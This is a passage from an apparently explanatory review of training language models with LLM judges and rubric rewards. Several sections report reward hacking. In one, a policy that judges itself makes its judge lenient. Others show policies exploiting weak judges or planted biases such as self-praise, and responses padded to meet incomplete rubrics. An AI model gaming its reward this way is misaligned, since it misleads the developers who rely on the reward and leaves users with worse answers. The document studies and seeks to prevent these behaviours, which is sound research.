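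They then trained Cohere's Command R7B, which started at 73.89 on IFEval, the test of checkable writing instructions.

| Judge | One verdict per response | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.80 | 84.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.58 | 85.00 |

Training with the program's own checks reached 88.92. The checklist helped the weaker judge, while the stronger one did about as well without it.

Errors in the checklists lowered scores more than errors in judging. In shorter runs with the larger judge, the IFEval score was 84.00 with DeepSeek-R1's checklists. Using the true list of requirements raised it to 86.58, and also replacing the judge with the program raised it to 87.20. A short story has no true list of requirements that could be used to correct a checklist. IFEval also doesn't measure the quality of the answer.

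Dash and colleagues also let the policy judge its own responses, which removes the need for a second model. Training can then raise the reward by making the judge more lenient. The IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps, which they attribute to the judge approving almost everything. Training the judge on labeled examples and penalising lenient verdicts prevented the collapse, but the best version reached only 77.02 after 100 steps.

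### One suspected error, checked outside

A long checklist is expensive, and many of its questions concern things that the text got right. *RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, looks for the one thing most likely to be wrong. For short biographies, training works like this:

1. The policy writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. A second model, the critic, names one claim in each biography that it considers false, and the sentence that contains it.
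3. A validator confirms that the sentence really makes that claim, then checks the claim against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the critic gets 1 and the biography gets 0. If it is true, the biography gets 1 and the critic gets 0.
5. Training makes successful biographies and successful accusations more likely.

If a critic could always find a false claim when a biography contained one, checking only the claim it picked would show whether the whole biography was correct. Real critics miss errors, so the critic is trained along with the policy.

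In eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, RLAC raised the share of claims that Wikipedia supported from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% but used 438,949 checks, compared with RLAC's 76,800. Training on a general reward model reached 72.3%. The evaluation covered only 50 people and used the same fact-checking tool as the training, which favours both fact-checking methods over the reward model. The reduction in checks is better established than the two-point lead in accuracy.

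An experiment with Qwen3-4B compared the trained critic with a frozen one. The frozen critic gave slightly higher accuracy, 82.5% against 81.7%, but the policy achieved this by writing fewer facts. Biographies averaged 17.8 correct and 3.8 incorrect facts with the frozen critic, and 21.6 and 4.8 with the trained one. Which is better depends on whether the reader cares more about completeness or avoiding errors.

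The method depended on the outside check. When random labels replaced the validator's decisions, accuracy ended at 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. The method is therefore limited to qualities that an outside source can settle, such as whether a birthplace matches Wikipedia. No comparable source can confirm that the ending of a story works.

### Ranking a group together

A judge can also make better use of the outputs by comparing them. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of outputs, so it learns nothing when they all get the same mark. Yet most judges score each output without seeing the others. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that these judges often gave the top mark to several translations of clearly different quality.

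Their alternative is to show the judge the whole group of translations and have it rank them, then assign scores that follow the ranking. A fluent mistranslation of an idiom can look acceptable alone but is easier to spot beside a translation that conveys the meaning. The scores mean little outside the group, which doesn't matter for GRPO because it only compares scores within a group.

The table shows how often judges ranked two translations in the right order. The average covers six tests. The table also gives separate results for one of them, which tests the translation of idioms, slang and specialised terms between Chinese and English.

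| Judge | Average, scored alone | Average, ranked together | Idiom test, scored alone | Idiom test, ranked together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.2% | 70.1% | 51.3% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.7% | 67.7% | 47.2% | 81.8% |
| Trained 7B judge | 48.6% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 73.9% |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 60.2% | – | 46.7% | – |

The gains are large and consistent, but some come from how the test scores ties. Equal scores count as wrong unless the translations are really tied, so a judge that often gives equal scores does badly even if it never scores the worse translation higher. Breaking ties correctly is still useful for GRPO. The idiom test also assumes that an expert's translation is always better than the best of four from a weaker model.

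Yang and colleagues trained GRRM, the 7-billion-parameter judge that ranks translations together, on rankings by Gemini, so it can reproduce Gemini's errors. They used it as the reward for a Qwen2.5-7B policy. The policy scored 7.5 BLEURT points higher than the same model after imitation training alone, averaged over translation from English into seven languages, and 16 points higher with an LLM judge. These gains reflect the whole effect of reinforcement learning, so they don't isolate the benefit of joint ranking.

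### When the judge accepts too much

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to separate two ways a policy can exploit a rubric reward. In the first, which they call verifier failure, the judge marks criteria as met when the response doesn't meet them. In the second, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves out something important.

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with ready-made rubrics. In each field, a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the responses in one training run, and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored them in another. A panel of three judges not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same responses against the same rubrics. Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76%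 in science.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept. They defined the exploitation rate as the weighted share of these criteria that all three outside judges rejected. With a weak training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong one, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The rate rose similarly under the weak judge for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

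The increase is more informative than the level, because a judge whose decisions vary at random also produces newly accepted criteria, and many of those will be mistakes even if the policy has learned no exploit. Some of the strong judge's apparent mistakes may actually be the panel's mistakes, since in a comparison with human experts, the strong judge matched the experts' decisions about as well as the panel's members did.

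An analysis of 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria found three common mistakes. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. In 35%, it treated something as stated when the response only implied it or left it out. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or merely the right topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

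HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, is a more independent measure. The untrained model scored 0.214. Training with the strong judge raised the score to 0.316. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then fell to 0.277. Training with the weak judge therefore still helped, but it should have stopped earlier, which the training reward did not show.

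Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same words without the rubric. In each run, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and under the weak judge it stopped improving partway through training.

When the untrained medical policy could see the rubric as it wrote, its responses earned 0.75 from the panel. Without the rubric, even the policy trained with the weak judge never exceeded 0.38. The model could already meet most of the criteria when it knew them, so much of what it still had to learn was which criteria to expect.

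### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. After a model received medical training with the strong judge, the outside judges preferred it to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics. Without rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. These are their average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
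|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' contents may explain this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% was for avoiding something, such as an error. After training, responses met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. Their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims rose with it.

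However, the comparison without rubrics was not entirely neutral. The judges had instructions to score a response that listed many items with several mistakes lower than a short, accurate one. This is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of response that the training produced. The large fall in conciseness is convincing, while the size of the fall in overall quality is less certain. The study also did not retrain a policy on rubrics with more weight on errors, so the imbalance is a likely but unproven cause.

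Training with the weak judge lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong judge. A stronger judge therefore reduced the harm from an incomplete rubric but did not eliminate it.

One proposed remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), hides a random part of the rubric at each step so that the policy never trains on the same version twice. Another, *RubricArmor* (2026), repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Hiding criteria may make a judge's quirks harder to exploit, but it can't add penalties that are missing from the rubric.

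### Biases planted on purpose

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced biases one at a time. One judge scored each response normally, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response itself, and a particular layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health questions.

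The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. On the instruction-following data, it began to use the favoured words after about 116 steps, the layout after 301 and self-praise after 478. The policy found a feature sooner if good responses already tended to contain it in the first 60 steps. Training reinforced the feature along with the good answers, before the bonus had much separate effect. The same pattern appeared on the health data, where exploitation started between steps 68 and 460. Although six runs are few, the pattern suggests that a policy may first exploit the biases most closely tied to quality, such as a preference for thorough answers.

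How fast an exploit spread depended partly on how easy it was to write. In most runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% over the 100 steps after exploitation began. The exception was the layout, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The damage was clearest with self-praise. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8, a policy trained without the planted bias scored 47.4, and the self-praising policy scored 36.1. A benchmark that relies on a judge could miss such damage. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares answers, the self-praising policy trained on the instruction-following data scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without the bias. A bonus of 0.5 for one feature is much cruder than a real judge's preferences, so the study is better evidence about which exploits appear first than about how much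 harm ordinary judges cause.

### Scoring stories

Creative writing has even fewer qualities that can be listed in advance. *Writing-Zero* (2025) gives its judge score ranges for qualities such as following instructions, usefulness and relevance. If a prompt asks for three examples and the response gives one, the response "partially follows" the instructions and earns 6 to 8 out of 10. The judge chooses the exact score within that range, and its choice can determine whether GRPO reinforces the response.

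*RLMR* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with mixed rewards, combines a score for writing quality with a check on the prompt's requirements. It adjusts the reward so that a story that breaks a requirement always has a negative advantage. Suppose four stories score 9, 7, 6 and 6 for quality, and the best one exceeds the word limit. Unadjusted, its advantage is +1.63. A fixed penalty of one point lowers its score to 8, which is still above the group's average. Lowering the score to 5 instead changes the advantages to −1.41, +1.41, 0 and 0, so training favours the best story that meets the requirements. The paper reports that writing improved, that the model scored 86.65% on IFEval and that human raters preferred its output. The method enforces the requirements that the check covers, but the quality score still comes from a learned model.

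*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties as training goes on. In fiction, the penalized flaws include garbled words mid-sentence, stories of well over 2,000 words that continue through repeated epilogues, and invented societies that exist only to illustrate one emotional lesson. Mahmoud and colleagues found few criteria of this kind. However, a developer can write such a penalty only after noticing the flaw.

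### Learning a rubric from good writers

Criteria written by a language model may reflect that model's taste. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta's AI research laboratory, FAIR. They removed a section from published computer science papers and had models write a replacement. LLM judges preferred the model's version to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of direct comparisons, depending on the writing model and the judge. With a standard rubric written by GPT-5.6, the model's version always scored higher.

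The team then looked for rubrics that score human experts' writing above a model's. One model wrote rubrics from a general instruction, and another repeatedly revised that instruction to raise the scores of human writing relative to model writing. On held-out papers, the average score for human text rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the average for model text fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The early rubrics had listed everything a section could mention, which rewarded a miniature version of the whole paper. The revised ones favoured concise writing and careful selection of content.

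To test whether such a rubric merely detects machine writing, Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.6's writing with human papers of low, medium and high quality. The human papers scored higher by 0.37, 0.95 and 1.39 points respectively, so the rubric scores also reflected differences in quality among the human papers.

Policies could still overfit to these rubrics. Training Qwen3.5-27B on the first set of rubrics for paper sections raised its score on that set from 8.1 to 11.0, where the human text scores 10, but lowered its score on a second set from 10.4 to 7.0. The team had written the second set to catch the trained model's remaining faults. Training on both sets brought the score on the second set back to 10.4.

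For fiction, the same model learned to continue stories from older books, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. Its rubric score from GPT-5.6 rose from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 10 for the original authors. In a blind comparison, the researchers who designed the method preferred the trained model's continuation to the original model's in 19 of 20 cases, which is a small sample.

### Counting semicolons

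After training, the stories had nevertheless become strange. Their average sentence had doubled in length, and the rubric had no exact measure of sentence length or punctuation. Li and colleagues therefore multiplied the rubric reward by a second score, computed by ordinary code that compares features of the story, such as sentence length, paragraphing, punctuation and variety of vocabulary, with those of the human author's continuation of the same passage.

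| Feature | Human authors | Before training | Rubric reward | Rubric and code rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.08 | 13.44 | 27.09 | 19.73 |
| Variation in sentence length | 12.58 | 6.44 | 14.83 | 12.23 |
| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Share of distinct words | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
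| Overall similarity to human authors | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The human authors used longer sentences and more semicolons than the untrained model did. Training with the rubric reward increased both past the human figures and moved paragraphing further away from them. Training with the code reward brought all three much closer to the human figures, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

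The features improved, as expected, because the code rewarded them directly. Overall similarity, at 0.71, was only slightly higher than before any training, and the share of distinct words moved a little further from the human figure. The unchanged rubric score is more useful, because it means the policy kept its gains from the rubric while the distortion was corrected. However, the code reward needs a human continuation of every training passage, so it is still reference-based, even though it compares the shape of the text instead of its words. The second score also doesn't show whether readers would enjoy the corrected stories more, since a passage can match human punctuation and still be dull.
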